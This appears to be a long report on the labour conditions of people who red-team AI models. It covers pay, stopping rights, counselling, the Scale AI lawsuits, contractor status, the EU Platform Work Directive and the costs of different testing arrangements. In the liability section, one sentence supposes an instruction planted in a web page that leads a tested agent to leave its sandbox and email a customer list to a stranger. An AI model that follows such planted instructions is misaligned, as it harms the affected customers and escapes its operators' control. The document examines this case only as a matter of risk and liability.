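A cap on hours can cost testers income unless they have other paid work. One platform representative proposed letting testers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Those who most need to earn quickly would probably still choose the harmful question, and the platform would need a steady supply of ordinary work.

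People who have given informed consent can still find a task worse than they expected. One worker told Qian and colleagues that they became stressed during a task but had "no option than to complete it". Several workers said they should at least be paid for what they had done before stopping, and one task designer agreed because unfinished work was still useful. Another worker would give up the money but didn't want a penalty for stopping.

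A tester who leaves halfway through a $45 task and receives partial pay of $22.50 still loses half the expected income. The KAIST rule of full pay is better for testers and may cost less than a developer fears. If one tester in 20 stops halfway through, paying them in full adds 2.5% of the pay budget. Some people could abuse the rule by accepting tasks and immediately leaving, so a vendor may need to look into repeated early exits. The vendor shouldn't lower a tester's rating for an occasional one.

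One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for disturbing work, and others thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some task designers were willing to pay more, but others worried that a higher rate would tempt people to accept material they would otherwise avoid. One suggested not advertising the extra money, but this would hide part of the offer from applicants. A fairer solution is to pay everyone on the campaign the higher rate, including those who switch to a milder subject.

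### Debriefing and ideas from other jobs

Other professions have had longer to work out how to deal with cruelty and suffering. Pendse and colleagues collected practices from four of these professions and suggested how red-teamers could use those practices.

Red-teamers could adapt two routines that actors use to leave a role behind. In "de-roling", actors remind themselves who they are apart from the character, for example by imagining the character as a separate person. In a debriefing, they talk to others about how it felt to play the part. A red-teamer working at home could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of the day. A group debriefing could cover how testers felt when an attack succeeded as well as how the attack worked.

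Pendse and colleagues take from therapists the idea of seeing one's work as part of a larger effort to protect people. Social workers can suffer from compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by constant contact with distress. One way to prevent it is to give each worker a mix of cases. The manager of a red-teaming campaign could similarly rotate testers between subjects.

Some conflict photographers treat disturbing material like radiation, with each exposure adding to a dose. They list their own signs of trouble, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, so they know when to take a break. They may also start with a small ritual, such as imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. Some news organisations have staff whose job is to notice when colleagues are distressed and direct them to help.

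Content moderators sometimes turn off the sound or make images smaller. Pendse and colleagues also recommend paying current or former testers to support others, offering written exercises to people who don't want to talk, and telling testers which safety features resulted from their work.

No trial has tested any of these practices, including KAIST's debriefing, on red-teamers. The evidence for moderators is somewhat better. Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked with colleagues had less distress, as did those who had mental health services available. But they didn't run an experiment, and employers that offer such services may treat people better in other ways.

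Some of these ideas probably won't work well for gig testers. A photographer may find meaning in showing the public what happened, but a tester under an NDA may never learn whether a report led to anything. Telling testers that their work protects society is also much cheaper than giving them time off, so companies may be tempted to do only that. Varying testers' assignments and telling them what has been fixed seem like the best places to start, since both could improve the testing even if they do little to reduce distress.

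Testers should be paid for debriefings, so a fifteen-minute debriefing after every two-hour session would add 12.5% to the cost of their time. To limit this cost, companies could hold weekly group debriefings for ordinary subjects and keep individual ones for the most disturbing work.

### Counselling after the work ends

A week of access to counselling may be enough after a single 45-minute task, but it is short for someone who has tested violent content for months. Since moderators' symptoms can outlast the job, counselling that ends with the contract could stop while a tester still needs it.

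Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators avoid counselling even when they can get it, because they fear upsetting the counsellor, don't want to relive the work or suspect that the counsellor will tell their employer. A developer can reduce the last worry by paying an independent service and promising in writing that the developer will never learn who used it. The counsellors should know what red teaming involves before the first tester calls.

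Giving testers a helpline number isn't enough by itself. One worker told Qian and colleagues that nobody would call a helpline run by an unrelated organisation, and that whoever set the task should provide the help. The objection was mainly about who is responsible, so an independent service that the developer arranges and pays for might answer it. One platform in the study had already provided access to mental health professionals for a red-teaming task.

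If 30 of the 300 testers on a campaign want counseling and each has four sessions at $150, the total is $18,000, or $60 for each of the 300 testers. The actual price will depend on where the testers live, but the calculation shows why a developer can often afford counseling that an individual contractor can't.

### When hundreds of people work at different hours

The KAIST study took place online, so its precautions don't require everyone to be in the same building, but some would take a lot of staff time. If 300 contractors each work five two-hour sessions a week, giving each one a separate observer would require 3,000 hours a week, or 75 full-time staff. Some of the other precautions are much easier to scale up.

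| KAIST precaution | A version for 300 remote contractors |
|---|---|
| Warning in the recruitment notice | The same, as long as the vendor includes it in every advert |
| Trauma questionnaire | Software can score it, but a trained person should contact those it excludes |
| Consent explained aloud | A short group call, with written consent for each new subject |
| Live observer | Someone on call during fixed shifts |
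| Full pay after stopping | The same, with a stop button in the testing interface |
| Break and debriefing | Timed breaks and a weekly group call in each time zone |
| Free counselling for a week | A longer period, with counsellors in the testers' languages |

The live observer is the hardest to replace. Fixed shifts would help, but they remove some of the flexibility that attracts people to gig work. Testers could instead rate their distress from 0 to 100 before and after each session, as the KAIST participants did, and a trained person could call anyone whose score rose sharply. People may report a low score if they think a high one will lead to less work, so whoever reads the scores shouldn't also assign the tasks.

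Watching remote workers through cameras or screen recordings could create a different problem, because a contractor who already distrusts the monitoring software is unlikely to see it as a form of care. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about how Outlier, Scale AI's platform, monitors its contractors. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators haven't found any wrongdoing.

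### What companies promise and what workers get

In its 2024 account of external red teaming, OpenAI recognises the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Developers have also made broader promises about workers they don't employ directly. For *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a 2025 report by the news agency AFP, Rojas asked several companies about their data workers.

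| Company | What it told AFP |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its subcontractors must follow rules on wellbeing for workers who handle sensitive content |
| OpenAI | It has strict rules on workplace safety and acts when a subcontractor breaks them |
| Google | It has a code of conduct for subcontractors and carries out regular audits |
| Scale AI | Workers get advance warning, can stop whenever they choose, and have mental health resources and an anonymous hotline |

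Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who labels images and helps lead a workers' association, told Rojas that people could spend a whole day looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without any mental health support. His association wants contracts that guarantee breaks and psychological help. In a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

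Even when companies offer support, it can be hard to use. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, spoke to people who moderated content for the outsourcing company Telus. They could see a psychologist only during their breaks, and two said they couldn't get an appointment because the psychologists were often overbooked. One moderator had seen a psychologist once and now preferred to spend the break smoking. Telus told TBIJ that licensed psychologists oversee its wellbeing programme and that it offers "unlimited wellness breaks".

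These accounts come from labelling and moderation, so they don't show how often red-teamers lack support. Still, they give developers good reason to check with workers instead of relying on a vendor's description. The promises to AFP didn't include figures on how many people had used the support or how many had stopped a task early.

It is also unclear who steps in when a vendor fails to protect testers. GlobalLogic, which helped train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several complained about pay and called for better conditions. Google told Rojas that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for those conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a tester who saw them might hesitate to report distress.

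### Lawsuits over disturbing assignments

The main American case on this kind of work is *Schuster v. Scale AI*. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that contractors filed it in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025 against Scale AI, Outlier and a related company, Smart Ecosystem. The contractors allege that the companies didn't properly disclose how disturbing the work was, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained.

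The contractors describe work close to red teaming. Some say they had to talk with a chatbot about traumatic subjects for hours at a time, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, an article on a law firm's blog. The contractors say they developed conditions including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", meaning harm from an organisation's failure to prevent or respond to distressing conditions. They allege negligence and breaches of California's unfair competition law.

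According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, Scale AI replied that contractors receive advance notice of sensitive work, can stop at any time and have access to wellness programmes. It also said it doesn't take projects involving child sexual abuse material. The contractors' complaint lists child sexual assault among the subjects they faced. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company could refuse to handle abuse images but still assign written conversations about abuse.

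There is no reported settlement in the contractors' case against Scale AI over disturbing prompts, and no reported ruling on whether the company harmed them. Scale AI's $12.5 million settlement over pay doesn't resolve the case, which King & Siegel describe as separate. Court records would show whether this has changed.

Reece Young and Ashley Velez, who sued TikTok in earlier cases, moderated extremely disturbing videos for the company but worked for outside companies. In the *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the main question was whether they had adequately alleged that TikTok controlled their work. A gig tester who works through a vendor and sues the developer could face the same question, and might find it difficult to answer without knowing which instructions came from the developer.

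Velez's contract with Telus also had an arbitration clause, which required her to take disputes to a private arbitrator. She sued TikTok, not Telus, but the judge still sent her claim to arbitration, according to Courthouse News. Testers should look for an arbitration clause before they sign, and ask a lawyer whether it could also cover claims against the developer.

The employer-side lawyers who wrote about *Schuster* advise companies to tell workers about the content, let them opt out, provide mental health support, and investigate complaints. A developer that already does these things faces less risk from the case, whichever side wins.

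### Signs that protection exists only on paper

A tester can ask whether they would still be paid if they stopped halfway through a session. If the coordinator doesn't know, the right to stop probably isn't part of the normal procedure. A warning that mentions only "sensitive content" is another bad sign, especially when the developer already knows that the campaign concerns suicide or torture.

Testers can ask the same practical questions about counselling, including how soon an appointment is available, whether the time is paid, who will know about it and when access ends. A vendor that offers counselling only in English to testers in six countries has overlooked those who may need it in another language.

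The developer should speak to some testers without the vendor present and ask whether they received the protections in the contract. It can also ask the vendor how many testers switched to another subject, stopped early or used counselling, provided the numbers don't identify anyone. If none of 300 testers did any of these in three months, the work may have been mild, but testers may also have been afraid to ask or unaware that they could. Even in the short KAIST sessions, one participant in 20 stopped early.

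## How the work differs from salaried security consulting

A salaried security consultant works for a firm that clients hire to attack their computer systems, including AI systems. The firm finds the clients, negotiates the contracts, and pays the consultant even in weeks when no client needs a test. Gig testers and invited experts may try the same attacks on the same model, but they work on very different terms. The table describes typical arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

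| | Gig tester | Invited expert | Salaried security consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | By the hour or task, and it can stop without notice | A fee for a few hours' work on top of a main job | A regular salary |
| Benefits | Usually none | Only those from the main job | Usually health cover, paid leave and a pension |
| Training | A short onboarding, often unpaid | A briefing on the model | Paid courses and supervision by senior colleagues |
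| Permission to test | The platform's terms and the task instructions | A contract with the developer | A signed document listing systems, methods and dates |
| Liability and insurance | The tester's own problem unless the contract says otherwise | The same, since the main employer's policy may not cover outside work | The firm signs the contract and normally carries insurance |
| What the developer receives | Separate attacks and ratings | Findings with a specialist's judgement | One report with a method, severity ratings and suggested repairs |
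| Credit | Usually none | Sometimes a named acknowledgement | The firm's name on the report |
| Career path | More tasks, or a job reviewing other people's work | A better reputation in the expert's own field | Senior consultant, manager, or a security job at a client |

### Income and benefits

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of information security analysts at $124,910 a year in May 2024. This is the closest official figure for American security consultants, although it includes many people who only defend networks. Employers also pay for insurance, leave, pensions and payroll taxes, which according to the Bureau make up about 30% of what private companies spend on an employee. A typical analyst therefore costs an employer about $178,000 a year.

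A gig tester earning $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for red teaming in the United States, would need 1,388 paid hours to match the salary. Matching the benefits as well would take about 1,980 hours, or 41 hours a week for 48 weeks. At Mercor's median of $50 an hour, matching both would take 74 hours a week.

Few gig workers are likely to get that much work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Most of these contractors do other kinds of AI training, and many may want only a few hours, so the average doesn't show how much work a keen red-teamer could find.

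Unsteady work causes more trouble for people with no other income than for, say, an invited expert with a hospital salary. In the Communications Workers of America survey of American data workers, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care. Red teaming generally pays more than data work, so red-teamers are probably better off on average.

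### Training and career

A junior consultant usually learns by working on real tests with someone more experienced, who points out what the draft report missed. Gig testers seldom get this. In the same survey, 87% of data workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A platform has little reason to spend a month training someone who may leave for a competitor the next week, while a consultancy can charge clients more for the same person once they are trained.

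Some contractors move into salaried jobs, though nobody publishes how often. Chloe Agape, who later sued Scale AI over wages, started there as a contractor in November 2023. By March 2024 she had a full-time hourly job, and the company then promoted her to a salaried role, according to Gazetteer SF.

Gig testers also find it hard to prove their skills, because an NDA may stop them from showing a prospective employer their best attack. Consultants have to keep clients' secrets too, but they can name their employer and get a reference from a manager. A developer could help testers at almost no cost by giving each one a letter stating the dates, hours and general type of testing.

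### Permission and liability

Before a consultancy starts a test, it normally agrees in writing which systems its staff may test, by what methods and when. Such an agreement doesn't always protect the staff. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire who had broken into a county courthouse at night to test its security. The state's judicial branch had hired the firm, and the men carried a letter of authorisation, but county officials disputed the state's right to permit the break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges about four months later. The men had an employer to defend them publicly, which a freelancer wouldn't have had.

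An AI red-teamer is much less likely than a security consultant to have to deal with the police, but still needs permission from whoever controls the system. A vendor can't authorise an attack on a developer's model unless the developer has agreed to it. A gig tester who doesn't know the client's name can't check whether the developer has agreed, and has to trust the vendor.

Liability is a practical concern when testing AI agents, because an agent can cause harm outside the test. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a web page, and the agent leaves its test environment and emails a real company's customer list to a stranger. If a consultancy ran the test, the company's claim would normally go to the consultancy and its insurer. A gig tester may have signed an indemnity clause promising to cover the platform's losses, and ordinary household insurance is unlikely to pay for a mistake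 at work.

A developer can remove most of this risk with a page of text. The page should name the model and the accounts testers may use, list the permitted methods, and include the developer's promise not to make claims against testers who follow the rules. The developer should also require the vendor to insure the work, and should ask to see the insurance policy.

### When a contractor is legally an employee

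Courts decide whether someone is an independent contractor by looking at how the work is actually done, and a contract that calls them one doesn't settle the question. Different laws use different tests. The test under US federal wage law is "economic reality", meaning whether the worker depends on the company for work or is in business for themselves.

California's test is stricter. According to King & Siegel, it treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an established independent business doing the same kind of work.

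A vendor that sells red teaming would struggle to show that red teaming is outside its usual business. It would also struggle to show that the tester is free from its control if it sets time limits and records the tester's screen. A freelance security researcher with a dozen other clients may well have an independent business, but that alone wouldn't be enough to make them an independent contractor.

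Invited experts could raise the same question, since a paediatrician who tests a chatbot for ten hours doesn't run a red-teaming business. Few people would sue over ten hours of well-paid work, and the answer would depend on the details, because California exempts some professions and many contracts between businesses.

No court has decided how these tests apply to red-teamers. The closest case for AI data work generally ended in a $12.5 million settlement by Scale AI, which denied liability. The judge has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers only people who worked for Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. A settlement sets no precedent, so another vendor could still argue that its testers are contractors.

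Clarkson Law Firm's suit against Surge AI, in the same San Francisco court, still has no reported ruling or settlement. A newer suit alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). It dates from 8 May 2026 and also has no reported outcome. It is in a federal court in Texas, which won't necessarily apply California's test.

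These cases also affect developers, because a vendor that has to start paying overtime and benefits will probably raise its prices, and one that loses a large judgment could go out of business in the middle of a campaign.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), should make it easier for some gig testers to claim employee status. It requires member states to presume that someone is a platform's employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work. The platform can then try to prove otherwise. California's rule favours workers more because it presumes employment without any initial evidence of control.

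The Directive covers work that people do entirely online, although most discussion of it concerns delivery riders and taxi drivers. A company counts as a platform if it organises paid work by individuals for a customer, provides the service at least partly through a website or app, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, appears to fit that description. In privacy complaints filed in October, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). The complaints rely on data protection law, so they won't settle whether the workers are employees. A small vendor whose staff assign tasks by email and don't track anyone would probably fall outside the Directive.

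The Directive applies based on where the tester works, not where the platform has its office. It covers someone in Lisbon who tests for a Californian platform, but not someone in Nairobi who tests for a German one. It probably doesn't cover experts whom a developer hires directly, because the developer isn't organising their work for a customer. A tester whom a platform engages through a staffing firm must get the same protection as one it contracts directly. A developer that buys testing through a platform is only the platform's customer, so the Directive doesn't automatically make it an employer.

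Some of the rights also apply to people who really are self-employed. By their first working day, a platform must tell them how it monitors them and which decisions it automates. Only a human may suspend them or close their account. If software contributed to a decision not to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons. Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave, which might help a tester whose work is confidential.

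One of the privacy rules could make it harder for vendors to look after their testers. From recruitment onward, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Software that scores a trauma questionnaire or flags a tester's rising distress could break this rule. A vendor with testers in Europe should take legal advice before copying such a procedure, and would probably be safer if an independent counsellor collected the answers and kept them off the platform.

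Member states had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to EUobserver's count, reported in the Hungarian article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive.

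Other countries are further behind. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted eight that hadn't published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Their article, published the day before the deadline, lists only three countries that had finished, and Lithuania isn't among them. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to court, although fines tend to come years later. In 2025 the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for missing the 2021 deadline to implement the whistleblower directive.

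A gig tester in Munich therefore can't rely on the new presumption yet, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. The tester can still claim employee status under existing German law. A tester in Milan should already have the presumption, but if the contract was already running on 2 December, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

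*Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that some unions fear governments will use the change to weaken current laws. The Directive says that the Directive itself isn't a valid reason for reducing existing protection, but a government could give a different reason.

### Why some people prefer gig work

Some gig testers don't want to become employees. The Communications Workers of America's report is highly critical of the industry, but it includes a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work. Someone who cares for a disabled parent may be able to test for two hours after midnight but not keep office hours. Others may already have a full-time job and have no use for a second. Bianet found that the people doing better-paid AI training included full-time employees adding a second income, as well as professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with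 advanced degrees who couldn't find jobs.

Some freelancers also enjoy the work. Katya, whose first Mercor project stopped after two days, found the model interesting to deal with, thought the pay was good and said it felt like having a real job, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature. But she was upset to lose the work without warning while she was saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat.

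Her complaint suggests that flexibility and security are more compatible than companies sometimes imply. She didn't object to choosing her own hours. A vendor could keep that freedom and still guarantee each tester a minimum payment if a project ends early, and employment law allows employers to let staff choose their hours. Such arrangements are probably rare mainly because they would cost the vendor more. Workers who need the money most may also praise flexibility because it is all they are offered, so vendors that survey testers about satisfaction should ask what they would choose if a steady job paid the same.

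### What 400 hours of testing would cost

Suppose an American developer wants 400 hours of testing before it launches a chatbot. It could use gig testers through a vendor, 20 invited experts for 20 hours each, or a consultancy. Vendors and consultancies rarely publish the figures needed for an exact comparison, so several numbers below are assumptions that a developer should replace with its own quotes.

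The gig testers earn the AITraining.jobs median of $90, and the vendor keeps 40% of what the developer pays. The experts get $120 an hour, a little more than the inflation-adjusted value of the $100 that most GPT-4 testers received in 2022.

At the official median salary, an analyst costs the consultancy about $86 per paid hour, including benefits. If clients pay for only 60% of those hours, the firm must recover $143 from each hour it bills. If management, insurance, tools and profit make up 35% of the price, the client pays $220 an hour.

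The developer's own staff also cost $86 an hour. They spend 120 hours briefing the gig testers and sorting their reports, 30 hours on the consultancy, and 180 hours on the experts, who each need vetting and a contract. Each group submits 40 reports. People who can't see each other's work often find the same fault, so half of the gig testers' reports are duplicates, compared with a fifth of the experts' and a tenth of the consultancy's.

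| | Gig testers through a vendor | Invited experts | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours of testing | $36,000 | $48,000 | $88,000 |
| Vendor's share | $24,000 | None | Included above |
| Developer's staff time | $10,320 | $15,480 | $2,580 |
| **Total** | **$70,320** | **$63,480** | **$90,580** |
| Different problems found | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| Cost per problem | $3,516 | $1,984 | $2,516 |

The gig testers have the lowest hourly rate but the highest cost per problem, mostly because so many of their reports are duplicates. If only 30% were duplicates, the testers would cost about the same per problem as the consultancy, and with fewer they would be cheaper. A developer can reduce duplicates by giving testers different subjects or showing them a list of known faults, which is much cheaper than changing supplier.

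The total bill is more sensitive to rates. At Mercor's median of $50, the gig testers' total falls to about $43,700, easily the lowest. If their pay stays at $90 but the vendor keeps 30% instead of 40%, the gig testers cost slightly less than the experts. The experts become the most expensive once their fee passes about $188 an hour. That could easily happen, since Surge AI advertises a median of $300 for roles in law, medicine and finance. At that rate, the experts' total would be $135,480.

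The weakest assumption is that everyone finds problems at the same speed. If the consultants submitted 60 reports instead of 40, with the same share of duplicates, each problem would cost about $1,680 to find, less than it would with the experts. A developer could test this assumption by giving each group a 20-hour trial on the same model before committing the rest of the budget.

Counting the problems found also gives a rude joke the same weight as a working weapon recipe. The developer should usually base the choice on what it wants to learn before considering price.

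Gig testers offer a wide range of languages and backgrounds. Within a few weeks, a vendor can find speakers of Bengali, Norwegian and Portuguese, along with teenagers' parents, night-shift nurses and people who write the way customers do. A consultancy with 30 staff in one city can't do that. But the vendor usually promises a number of hours or attacks, so if nobody tested medical advice in Portuguese, it may be unclear who was responsible for the omission.

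Invited experts offer knowledge that the developer can't otherwise get. A virologist may see in ten minutes that a model's frightening answer wouldn't work in a laboratory, while 300 crowdworkers might never notice. Each expert can take responsibility for a judgement in their own field, but none is responsible for what the group as a whole didn't cover.

A consultancy gives the developer a method and someone to call when the method fails. It can explain what its staff tried, what they didn't try and why, and the developer can ask it to test the fix. But a security firm may treat a chatbot like any other computer system and look for ways to steal data when the real problem is, for example, bad advice about eating disorders.

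Many developers will want a mix of testers. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, might give most of the testing hours to gig workers who speak the patients' languages, have a few doctors judge the worst answers, and hire a consultancy to test whether one patient can see another's records.

### Are outsiders more independent?

In all three arrangements, the developer chooses the testers, pays them directly or through someone else, and can decide not to hire them again, although developers often present outside testing as independent.

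Outsiders have one clear advantage over a developer's own staff. They didn't build the model, and they won't be promoted for launching it. Gillespie and colleagues note that even an employee with expertise in social harms may have conflicting incentives, and may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking company norms or an NDA. But they also note that employees typically have job security, so an employee risks less than a gig tester by delivering bad news.

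An experiment in another industry provides good evidence that the payment arrangement matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

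The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Red teaming also differs from chimney testing, where there is a true reading that someone else can check the next day. A red-teamer who wants to please the client can stop looking for attacks a little early without falsifying anything, and nobody can easily prove that they missed a better one.

The three kinds of tester face this pressure to different degrees. A hospital doctor who earns $2,000 from a developer has little to lose by annoying it, unless the invitation helps their career. A consultancy with 40 clients can survive losing one, but a small specialist firm may not. A gig tester often doesn't know who the client is and so has no wish to please it, but still depends on the platform for more work. The share of a tester's income that comes from the developer is therefore a better guide to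 independence than whether the tester is an employee.

Several developers could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement by paying into a common fund and having an outside body choose the testers from an approved list, set a fixed fee, and send a second team to repeat part of the work. A single developer can do a smaller version by hiring two firms that don't know about each other and publishing both results. If one firm reports no faults and the other finds six serious ones, the developer learns about the quality of the first firm's work as well as about the model.
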